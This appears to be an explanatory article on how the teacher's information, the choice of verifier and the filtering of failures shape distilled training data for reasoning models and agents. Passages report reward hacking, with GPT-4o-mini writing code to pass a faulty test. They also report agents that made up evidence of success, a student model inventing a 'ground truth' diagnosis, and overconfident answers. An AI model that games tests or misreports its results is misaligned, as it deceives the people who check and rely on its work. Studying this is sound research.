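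Imitation can now transfer more than style. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on the same 800 reasoning traces from strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Some of these students then scored up to 2.6 times as high as before on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, while others of similar size and starting accuracy got worse. The traces often expressed doubt, with "Wait" appearing 77 times in each on average. Before fine-tuning, the students that improved had already given such words a reasonable probability, while those that got worse had given them a very low one. The researchers conclude that the students mainly learned a habit of putting doubt into words, since 800 examples are far too few to teach much mathematics.

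### Teachers with the solution in view

Teacher and student can be copies of the same model but have different information, because a developer can show the teacher the solution. The teacher then produces an answer-in-view trace, a reasoning trace written with the correct answer or solution available. Zelikman and colleagues used such traces in *STaR* to get training examples from questions that the model failed.

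Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution changes a model's wording. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on its larger model's outputs, and 100 mathematics problems that the small model solved in one to four of eight attempts. They had it answer each problem with four different amounts of help and counted how often its answers used ten words that tend to express doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

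| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The written-up solution, without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Its own earlier response, written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

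Much of the fall in uncertainty words from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from length, because responses written with the full solution in view were about seven times shorter. Per 1,000 tokens, uncertainty words fell from 14.0 to 4.7, a factor of three.

The researchers define the strength of a hint c as the amount by which it reduces the entropy, or spread, of the possible correct responses y* to a problem x:

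I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

The full solution must be at least as informative as anything cut or derived from it. The formula doesn't imply that the model's earlier response is a stronger hint than the written-up solution alone, but the accuracy figures suggest that it is.

The teacher's confident tone was justified when it could see the full solution. It was right 98% of the time, and the average entropy of its next-token probabilities was 0.218, compared with 0.385 when it worked unaided. The uncertainty words in its unaided responses also mostly reflected real uncertainty, since the average entropy at those words was 1.34. A student trained on the guided responses has to write just as confidently without seeing the solution.

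Counting ten words is a crude way to measure doubt, because "actually" and "likely" often don't express it and a phrase like "I'm not sure" contains none of the ten. Kim and colleagues chose the words by having GPT-5 pick out expressions of doubt in 9,600 traces from eight models. The ten words covered 75% to 93% of the most frequent expressions, depending on the model family. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 count whole expressions of doubt in responses from models before and after training, and its counts changed in the same direction as the word counts.

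### Two sets of 800 correct responses

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on its own correct responses. One training set had 800 responses it wrote unaided, with about 12,000 tokens each. The other had 800 responses it wrote with the full solution in view, with about 2,000 tokens each. The scores below are percentages on four mathematics tests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
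|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| After unaided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| After solution-guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every response in both sets was correct, so the success filter cannot explain the difference between the two students. Training on correct responses alone did little harm to accuracy when the teacher had worked unaided, as the student has to. But the experiment had no set that included failures, so it doesn't show what removing them does.

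Response length could instead explain the damage. A student trained on 2,000-token responses may stop too early on problems where it used to write 13,000 tokens. The amount of training text is a less likely cause, since the solution-guided set was about six times smaller and changed the model far more.

A similar decline appeared in training that used no fixed set of examples. In on-policy self-distillation, as in the method of Ai and colleagues, a teacher scores each token of the student's own attempts. Here the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the solution, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the copy's. The loss is

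L = Σ KL( p(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )

x is the problem, c is the solution, y₍<t₎ is the part of the attempt before token t, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The sum runs over every token in the attempt.

This loss does not filter out failures, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 still fell by about 40%. When the researchers instead used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that weights each attempt against others at the same problem, as in *K2-Horizon*, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.0%. The probabilities from the copy that could see the solution differed from the student's especially strongly at words of doubt. For one form of "Hmm", the gap was 6.8 times the average.

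One of the self-distilled model's wrong answers shows what can be lost. The problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The model worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the digits in the top row must add up to 8. It then ignored the condition on the top row, counted ten possibilities for each column and multiplied them to get 1,000. It checked this result against the problem's example grid, which fits both the right and the wrong reasoning. The GRPO-trained model applied the condition, tried several more grids and reached the correct answer, 45.

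These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, but some results suggest overconfidence. Self-distillation reduced the model's average token entropy from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. A model whose token predictions become more certain while it gets more answers wrong is probably overconfident. Confirming this would require comparing the probabilities of whole answers, or the model's stated confidence, with its accuracy.

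The copy that could see the solution stayed fixed in these runs. When the researchers instead updated it slowly to follow the student, responses became shorter still and accuracy fell further. They interpret this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student makes the teacher more confident, which makes the student more confident in turn.

### Is the missing doubt to blame?

Kim and colleagues tested whether losing uncertainty words was itself harmful by running GRPO with a penalty on the ten words, without showing the model a solution. Wherever the model wrote one of these words, the researchers set the attempt's weight at that word to −0.5 unless it was already lower, so training made the word less probable even in correct attempts.

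Responses again became shorter and less accurate, though by less than under self-distillation, possibly because the list omits other ways of expressing doubt. Suppressing these words is therefore enough to lower accuracy somewhat. The test still doesn't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of shorter responses, because a model that seldom writes "wait" also has fewer occasions to rework a step.

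In the companion paper on information allocation, Kim and colleagues tested the wording in another way. They told five models to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 correct traces from each and fine-tuned each model on its own traces. The models did not see the solutions while writing these traces. All five got worse on AIME 2024. The largest model (32 billion parameters) fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the largest model's drop is 11 problems. Another model fell from 16.7% to 10.0%, a drop of two problems that could easily be chance.

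The same paper shows that doubt can help a model even if it doesn't reliably indicate an error. When reasoning models spontaneously questioned a step that contained no visible mistake, they were on a wrong path only about a quarter of the time. But when the researchers cut failed attempts short, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue, about 15% of the attempts reached the right answer. Letting the model continue from the cut without the phrase also corrected some attempts, but almost none when it had only the last tenth to rewrite.

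A student that loses this habit may therefore become less accurate without its remaining doubts becoming any worse as a signal.

Telling the teacher to add doubt did not solve the problem. In the self-distillation study, a teacher that could see the solution and was told to include as much uncertainty as possible wrote 31.4 uncertainty words per response instead of 8.8. That is about 10 per 1,000 tokens, not far below the 14 in unaided responses, but self-distillation with this teacher still caused a large loss of accuracy. This is probably because a teacher that already has the solution makes few wrong turns, so the student gets little practice in recovering from them, even when the teacher's responses contain many uncertainty words.

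### Why chemistry improved

Self-distillation doesn't always do harm. Hübotter and colleagues, who developed the version that Kim and colleagues tested, found that it beat GRPO on science questions, tool use and programming while producing much shorter responses with fewer uncertainty words.

Kim and colleagues explain the difference by task coverage, which is how varied the problems are and how closely the test resembles the training. The chemistry data contain 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions are a tenth of the same collection. The programming benchmark has 131 problems, all of which appear in both training and testing. The mathematics data contain about 14,000 different problems, and the test problems come from elsewhere. A model trained on many questions of one type can leave out expressions of uncertainty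 and give shorter answers, but it may need those expressions to solve a problem unlike any in its training data.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 1, 8, 64, 128 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. Performance on new problems dropped most when the training set was small, but even after training on the full mathematics set, the model scored lower on AIME 2024 than it had before training. Its accuracy on the easier AMC 2023 test rose from 67% to 73%, which fits the idea that doubt matters more for harder problems.

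The results support the explanation within mathematics. They don't show that coverage explains the different results in mathematics and chemistry, because the subjects differ in other ways too. A more direct test would be to train on a wide range of chemistry problems and see whether the gain disappears.

### A phrase that only the teacher could justify

A reasoning trace written with the answer in view can also reveal that its writer had the answer. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to diagnose rare diseases. Its teacher, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, received 18,388 patient cases with the correct diagnoses and wrote a reasoning trace for each. In one trace, it goes through an 18-year-old's muscle weakness and blood test, then writes that it thinks the "ground truth" (the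 usual term for the correct answer in a dataset) is nemaline myopathy.

The student received only the patient's case, but it still learned to use the phrase. In 2,000 test cases, it wrote "ground truth is" and the name of a disease in 33.9% of its responses, and the disease was wrong in 89.1% of those. When the disease was wrong, the student still gave it as its final diagnosis about three quarters of the time. This is very close to the problem with the two boxes. The teacher really had the answer, but the student makes one up and uses it as if someone had supplied it.

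The student was right in 20.5% of the cases where it didn't use the phrase, and in 2.7% of those where it used the phrase with a wrong disease. At least part of the gap arose because the second group of cases was harder. When the teacher worked without the diagnosis, it never used the phrase, yet it got 9.6% of the second group right, compared with 17.9% of the first.

Singh and colleagues trained another student on the same traces after deleting every such phrase, whether or not the attempt had succeeded. All 18,388 cases stayed in the data. The phrase almost vanished from the new student's responses, and accuracy rose from 17.2% to 19.6%.

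The deletion also changed the tone. Self-corrections fell from 0.83 to 0.15 per response, below the teacher's 0.28, and expressions of uncertainty fell from 4.53 to 2.12. The researchers suggest that the phrase had prompted some of the self-corrections, because the student would write down a supposed correct answer and then argue against it. The new student was slightly more accurate and sounded much surer, but it was still wrong in four cases out of five. It corrected itself somewhat more often when it was wrong than when it was right, but the difference could be due to chance.

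The gain in accuracy is small, and the researchers trained each student only once, so some of the gain may be luck. All the models also did poorly at the task. A simple search that matches a patient's case to the one with the most similar wording gets 39% right.

### What to decide before generating the data

The first decision is what the teacher may see. If it sees only what the student will see, the uncertainty it expresses will fit the student's situation better, but problems it can't solve unaided will drop out of the data. A short hint could be a compromise. Kim and colleagues found that giving the teacher the written-up solution without its reasoning raised the teacher's success rate from 30% to 78% and reduced its uncertainty words by only 12%. But self-distillation with this hint still left the 7-billion-parameter model below its starting accuracy on new problems. Showing the teacher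 the full solution makes most sense when the student will face questions much like those in its training, as in chemistry.

The developer also has to decide whether the student could know what each example asserts. For short facts, the developer can use the method of Gekhman and colleagues, which is to ask the student each question many times and check whether it is ever right. In their tests, dropping the facts that the student never got right barely reduced accuracy. Keeping only the facts it always gets right would be a mistake, though, because training on those gave an accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for training on facts where its most probable answer was right only some of the time.

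Longer examples contain many claims, and Gekhman and colleagues did not settle how to check them. A developer can still ask where the writer got each claim. If a claim came from a tracking screen, a file or a test run, the example should include that source. If the student won't have access to the source once deployed, the example should show it looking up the information or asking for it.

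## Choosing the test of success, and the tone it selects

Even if the teacher has no information that the student will lack, the verifier can change the tone of the training data. An answer key checks only the final answer, and a test suite tests only what the code does. Human raters and reward models (models trained to score outputs) score the whole response, so its wording can affect whether it passes.

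### What an answer key lets through

"I don't know" never matches an answer key. Suppose a teacher attempts a hard question 100 times, admits ignorance in 50 attempts, and guesses in the other 50, with 10 guesses correct. Only those 10 guesses pass, so the teacher always answers in the resulting data, even though it abstained half the time. Filtering programming attempts with a test suite has the same effect, because the tests still fail when an agent stops and admits it can't fix a bug. A hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's $10" can pass, provided $10 is correct.

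Sampling more attempts lets more lucky guesses pass the filter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3, when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model that picked dates at random would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right each time, so 100 attempts would include at least one correct date about 24% of the time. The filter would keep that attempt, and nothing in its text would distinguish it from an answer the model knew.

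Grading against an answer key also rejects requests for clarification. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models gave 471 answers to questions that referred to missing context, and only 27 of those answers stated an assumption or noted that the context was missing. The models were wrong 52% of the time. An answer key would pass the other 48%, in which the model's unstated assumption happened to be right.

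### The argument that grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading has the same fault. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

Of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a made-up fact. Several of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and such a grader can mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

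"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves that a model trained on error-free text will still produce falsehoods, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The way answers are graded then explains why later training doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know" instead.

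Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it then beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which is true exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 costs 1 point per error, and a threshold of 0.9 costs 9.

Penalizing wrong answers would change an exam score, or a reward in reinforcement learning, but it wouldn't change which outputs pass a success filter. The filter already discards wrong answers, whether they score 0 or −9. To keep abstentions in the data, a developer has to count some of them as successes.

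A model may invent an answer because it can't recall the fact or because training rewarded it for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that the analysis by Kalai and colleagues doesn't separate these two causes, and proposes an experiment to complement their theory. The experiment compares requests about real but obscure works with requests that have no answer. The model's ability to retrieve the fact is nearly the same in both cases, but the honest answer differs.

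*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations for hallucination besides the grading argument. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. If that is right, better grading can't remove every error, but it could still make errors rarer, since a model that abstained on every question would make none. The second is that human raters favour responses that agree with them, a preference that an answer key would not reveal.

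The rule that decides which outputs to keep removes abstentions from the training data, however this debate ends and whatever made the teacher guess.

### Judges that mark down doubt

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person has chosen the better one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested such a model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, using questions about capital cities and 30 common ways of phrasing a reply. Plain replies ("It's...") scored 4.03 on average. Replies that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and replies that expressed doubt scored −1.86.

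The standard training formula for reward models converts a difference in scores, d, into a predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring reply, 1/(1 + e^−d). The gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful replies therefore predicts that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The human choices used to train this reward model were far less lopsided. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and in direct comparisons raters picked doubtful texts about 9% less often than plain ones. The replies were very short, which may have exaggerated the reward model's bias because there was little to score except the wording.

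The raters may also have had good reason to reject some doubtful texts, since many of those texts may have been wrong. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models from 2023 to express their confidence, 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty.

Raters did not favour emphatic certainty either. It was slightly more common in the texts they rejected. But a model can sound sure without emphatic wording. In a separate test, 25 people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on answers that stressed certainty.

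In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence stated in a response and kept the rest of it fixed. They took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line giving a random confidence from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. Every reward model they tested tended to score the same response higher when the stated confidence was high, even if it was the worse of its pair. The bias was weaker when they removed an instruction that explained the confidence scale.

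They then trained Llama3-8B by reinforcement learning with different reward models. The table gives results for direct answers, without written reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA calibration error | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
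| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 20.8 | 41.1% | 46.1 |
| Ordinary reward model, no requests for confidence | 76.4% | 17.3 | 46.5% | 42.5 |
| Ordinary reward model, some prompts request confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | 44.1% | 54.8 |
| Corrected reward model, same prompts as above | 77.1% | 12.1 | 47.0% | 39.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this model's calibration error on four of the six tests, although Leng and colleagues summarize it as making calibration worse. Accuracy had improved on those four tests, so the same high confidence was closer to being justified.

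The damage is clearer when some training prompts asked for a confidence score, because the score could then affect the reward. Calibration error rose above its starting level on five of the six tests. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, the average stated confidence of the model in the third row was about 99% or higher on both tests.

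The run in the last row used the same prompts with a reward model retrained to favour high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. Calibration error fell well below its starting level, which suggests that the judge was the cause.

Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) assumes that an unbiased judge should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. Every reward model it tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained a hedge. A correction based on how the models represent hedging internally reduced the bias in all of them.

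People can also penalize hedged answers that are correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI partner's turns in a dialogue. When hedges appeared only on wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, it also hedged some correct turns, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. If acceptance decided what went into the training data, hedging would exclude 44% of the correct turns that would have been accepted with plain wording. The study treats the drop from 87% to 49% as descriptive, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere.

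Some judges have the opposite weakness and reward excessive hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions and has to guard against captions that score higher by hedging everywhere, presumably because a vague claim is harder to mark as wrong. It allows a number of hedges proportional to the caption's length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each additional hedge.

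### Choosing the best of n samples

Developers often have a teacher model write n responses and keep the one that a judge scores highest. This can turn a judge's slight preference for confident wording into a strong bias in the training data.

Suppose half of a teacher's responses contain a hedge, and hedged and unhedged responses are equally good. The judge's scores for unhedged responses are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and its scores for hedged ones are a point lower, from −1 to 9. A hedged response can win only if no response scores above 9. Each response has a 5% chance of being unhedged and scoring above 9, so the chance that none does is 0.95ⁿ. In that case a hedged response wins about half the time:

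share of winners with a hedge ≈ ½ × 0.95ⁿ

The share of winning responses that contain a hedge falls from 41% with 4 samples to 22% with 16 and 2% with 64. The judge's bias stays the same, but with more samples, it is more likely that some unhedged response scores higher than any hedged one could.

Filtering with an answer key alone doesn't have this effect, because it leaves the mix of correct solutions unchanged. The effect returns if the developer then uses a reward model to choose among the correct solutions.

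### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A correct answer doesn't show that the model reasoned correctly. Yuan and colleagues kept a solution about enrolment in a German class that reached the right answer because a second mistake cancelled the first.

Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning make up a larger share of the passes on hard questions. Suppose sound reasoning always gives the right answer and faulty reasoning gives it 10% of the time. If 80% of attempts reason soundly, faulty reasoning accounts for about 2% of the passes. If only 5% reason soundly, it accounts for about 66%. A developer who samples hard questions many times to keep them in the data will therefore collect many solutions that are right by accident.

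A success filter can also let through a tendency that never affects the answers it checks. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, used programming problems in which one test case was wrong. To pass that test, a model has to write code that returns the wrong output for that input, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant hacking, and it hacked 28% of the time.

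The researchers sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only honest solutions. They used another model to look for hacks, then searched for any it had missed and removed two or three, which left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these without the instruction that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, GPT-4o-mini hacked more often than before training, although every solution in its training data was honest.

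The reasoning traces offer a likely explanation. In half of them the model mentioned the test cases, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them. In one, the model noticed that a test listed 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered working around the error but decided to write the correct code first. In another, asked for the largest of three numbers, it planned to return the first one in certain cases to satisfy the tests. It then wrote correct code that didn't follow this plan, so the trace passed along with the code.

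Hidden statistical traits that pass between copies of the same model could also explain the result. To check, the researchers trained other models on the same data. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before this training, hacked less. But each model hacked more than it did when trained on the data with the original instruction left in, so hidden traits are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

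The harm came from removing something the teacher had seen, in this case the instruction, as with answer-in-view traces. The filter alone didn't cause it, because GPT-4o-mini hacked less after training with the instruction left in. One reader suggested that filtering might leave mainly problems where hacking is unnatural, so that the model learned to discuss hacks in the wrong setting. Sampling ten attempts per problem makes this less likely, since an honest attempt often survives even where hacking is common. Training on the code without the reasoning would better test whether the traces cause the effect, but the researchers had not tried it.

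The researchers confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think it explains why leading models hack tests. They didn't measure confidence, but a test of the final code doesn't check tone, so a habit of sounding certain could get through the selection in the same way.

### Changing the verifier

Developers can give credit for abstaining. A grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has the grader mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader must ignore explanations and linguistic cues, so a hedge shouldn't affect the mark.

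The developer must still decide which abstentions to keep. Keeping all of them would teach the student to abstain on questions it can answer. The threshold t from Kalai and colleagues suggests a better rule. For each question, the developer keeps the correct answers if the success rate among attempted answers is above t, and keeps the abstentions otherwise. With t at 0.5, the hard question from the first example would contribute its 50 abstentions and none of its ten lucky guesses. If the teacher and student are different models, the developer should use the student's success rate, or the student will learn to answer questions that only the teacher can answer.

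Developers can also score the reasoning separately from the answer and discard traces that fail either check. This matters most on hard questions, where more of the passing answers come from faulty reasoning. For the hacking experiment, one of the researchers predicted that halving the number of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini. But the scorer also sees how the reasoning is worded, so this check can bring back the bias against doubt that an answer key avoids.

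Before using any such judge, a developer can test whether its score changes when only the tone does. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to a model's explanations, shows one way to prepare the test answers. It makes hedged, neutral and confident versions of the same text by swapping words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", then checks that the swaps haven't changed other features such as length. The test should include both right and wrong answers. For a success filter, the three versions of an answer only need to get about the same score, but a reward used in reinforcement learning should score a hedged wrong answer above a direct one.

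Counting hedges in the kept and discarded outputs is an easier check, but the counts need to be adjusted for length. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports such counts for pairs of responses used to train reward models. In one set, the preferred responses had 4.4 hedge words per 100 tokens and the rejected ones 4.1. The raw averages, 6.05 and 4.43 per response, make the difference look larger because the preferred responses were also longer.

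## Deciding whether to discard failed attempts

A run that passes its final test can still contain mistakes. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by agents that do programming tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Seven models in three agent programs attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose tests check only the final state of the computer. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Training data made up of these successful runs would therefore include many mistakes, but only ones that did not prevent success.

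A model trained only on successful runs would also see good reactions to signs of trouble. Error messages and other such signs appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). When they appeared, the agent acted on at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible. These figures imply that the agent responded in about 56% of all runs with such signs, so keeping only the successful runs would raise the share to 92%.

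Keeping the failed runs would do little to teach a student model to admit that it cannot succeed, because only 18% of them stopped soon after recovery became impossible. In the rest, the agents kept trying to fix the wrong problem, repeated an approach that had already failed, ran checks that could no longer help, or made up evidence of success.

Discarding failed attempts can make a mistake rarer in the training data while keeping the examples that show how to recover from it. Suppose a teacher attempts 1,000 tasks and starts working in the wrong folder in 300 of them. It recovers and completes the task in 30 of those, and it succeeds in 560 of the other 700. The mistake occurs in 30% of all attempts but in only 30 of the 590 successes, or about 5%, and all 30 show how to recover. The full set has ten times as many examples of the mistake, but the teacher never corrects it in 90% of them,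 so a student trained on the full set will usually continue in the wrong folder too.

### Five ways to use one failed run

Zhao and colleagues describe a real run of this kind, in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose changes are tracked by the program git. At step 2, the command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder from step 7 to step 22. Git reported only at step 23 that the folder was not a repository.

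Most of a developer's options for this run amount to choosing weights in the training loss:

L = −Σ w · log p(a | h)

Here a is one step of a run, h is everything before it, p is the student's probability for the step, and w is the step's weight. The sum covers every step of every run. Under a success filter, each step of the failed run has a weight of 0, so the student isn't trained on any of the run, including any pages that the agent wrote well. If the developer keeps everything, each step has a weight of 1, and the student learns to write such pages but also to enter a folder without checking that it is there.

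Step masking gives the bad steps a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1. The bad steps stay in the text that the student reads, but training doesn't make the student more likely to write them. Deciding which steps are bad is difficult. If the developer masks only step 2, the student still learns from 16 steps that write pages in the wrong folder. If the developer masks everything up to step 22, the student doesn't learn from the good work on the pages, and learns mainly from the agent's response to the error message.

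The developer can also keep every step and add a label, such as a line at the start saying that the attempt failed. The developer labels successful runs as successes and later adds that same label to users' requests. If a student copied the labelled data perfectly, its outputs under the success label would follow p(τ | x, success), the same distribution that the success filter leaves. Labelling can therefore help only because real students copy imperfectly and may learn useful things from both kinds of run. A label at the end would instead train the student to predict whether an attempt had worked.

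Finally, a negative weight makes the failed run less probable, as in the reinforcement learning used for *K2-Horizon*. The run's good steps also become less probable, unless successful attempts at the same task contain similar steps and raise their probability again. If the set of failures is fixed, the developer also needs to limit how far training lowers their probability. Log-probability has a maximum of 0, which limits how far training can raise it for a success, but it has no minimum, so training can keep lowering the probability of a failed run that is already very improbable and damage other behaviour in the process.

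### Keeping or masking failures in programming data

The comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data below measured only how many tasks a student model solved, so they can show whether discarding failures reduces ability but not whether it causes overconfidence.

Slinko and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on runs from an existing collection of programming attempts, 39% of which had succeeded. Claude 4 Sonnet marked harmful steps without knowing whether each run had succeeded. They tested each fine-tuned model seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

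| Training runs | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in seven attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | not given |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% | 41.2% |

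Training on failures alone produced most of the improvement over the original model. The student probably learned how to operate the agent program and navigate a code repository, which doesn't require the final patch to be correct. But successes were better data. Adding 5,000 failures to 5,000 successes lowered the score by 2.4 points, even though it doubled the training data.

In *daVinci-Agency*, by contrast, training on unfiltered trajectories halved GLM-4.6's average score, possibly because the model was already a capable agent. It would then have had less to learn about how an agent works, and imitating mistakes would have hurt its performance more.

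With harmful steps masked in the failures, the combined set beat the successes alone by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). Some of this gain may come from the extra data, because the combined set had twice as many runs and Slinko and colleagues did not train a student on 10,000 successes. Comparing the masked and unmasked failures avoids this problem, since both sets contain the same 5,000 runs. Masking added about one point there, but the masked failures still did not match 5,000 successes.

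The model that marked harmful steps was inaccurate. On 444 steps that people had labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it marked were not harmful. It marked 4.1% of the steps in successful runs and 7.1% in failed ones. If its error rates were the same in both sets, the true shares of harmful steps would be about 9% and 15%. Masking the marked steps in successful runs as well as failed ones reduced the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, perhaps because some of these steps were useful.

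### When the teacher changes too

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to favour training on failures. They turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks for terminal agents, then fine-tuned two Qwen3 students on runs from several teachers. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the student with 32 billion parameters solved 16.1% of tasks after training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, and 15.4% after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The 8-billion-parameter student did worse with the failed runs, solving 3.5% of tasks compared with 5.6% after training on the successful ones and 2.5% before training.

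This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failure, because the successes and failures came from different teachers. After training on 8,100 successful runs from DeepSeek-V3.2, the larger student scored 20.6% and the smaller one 10.5%. Two smaller sets of DeepSeek successes are closer in size to the set of 2,500 failures. The larger student scored 19.1% after training on 1,700 successes without error messages, and 13.8% after training on 1,100 successes on hard tasks. Its 16.1% from the failures falls between these scores, and the number and difficulty of the tasks could explain either gap. The smaller student did better with both sets of successes (7.9% and 7.1%) than with the failures.

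Claude Opus 4.6 was the best teacher at solving tasks, but its runs were the least useful for training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely it looked at a file or folder before acting on it. It did so before 2.5% of its actions, compared with 13.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers told it to inspect things first, the share rose to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. All these runs were successful, so an outcome filter would have kept them all.

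The researchers also masked the steps in which DeepSeek-V3.2 only inspected its surroundings. The student could still read those steps and their results, but its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. This supports the assumption behind step masking, that a student mostly doesn't learn to produce steps it only reads. It also shows that masking the wrong steps can make the student perform worse.

Runs with more mistakes and recoveries did not make better training data. Yang and colleagues compared the longest and shortest successful runs for each of 1,100 hard tasks. The longest runs averaged 3.8 steps with errors and the shortest 2.7, but the larger student model scored 12.7% when trained on the longest and 13.9% when trained on the shortest. The longest runs also differ in other ways, such as wasted steps, so this doesn't show that recoveries have no value.

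### Filtering by outcome and by behaviour

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose task is to train a model. The researchers filtered the teachers' runs by outcome, keeping those whose final model had measurably improved. They also filtered by behaviour, removing runs with known bad habits, such as trying one training recipe after another without examining what the model got wrong.

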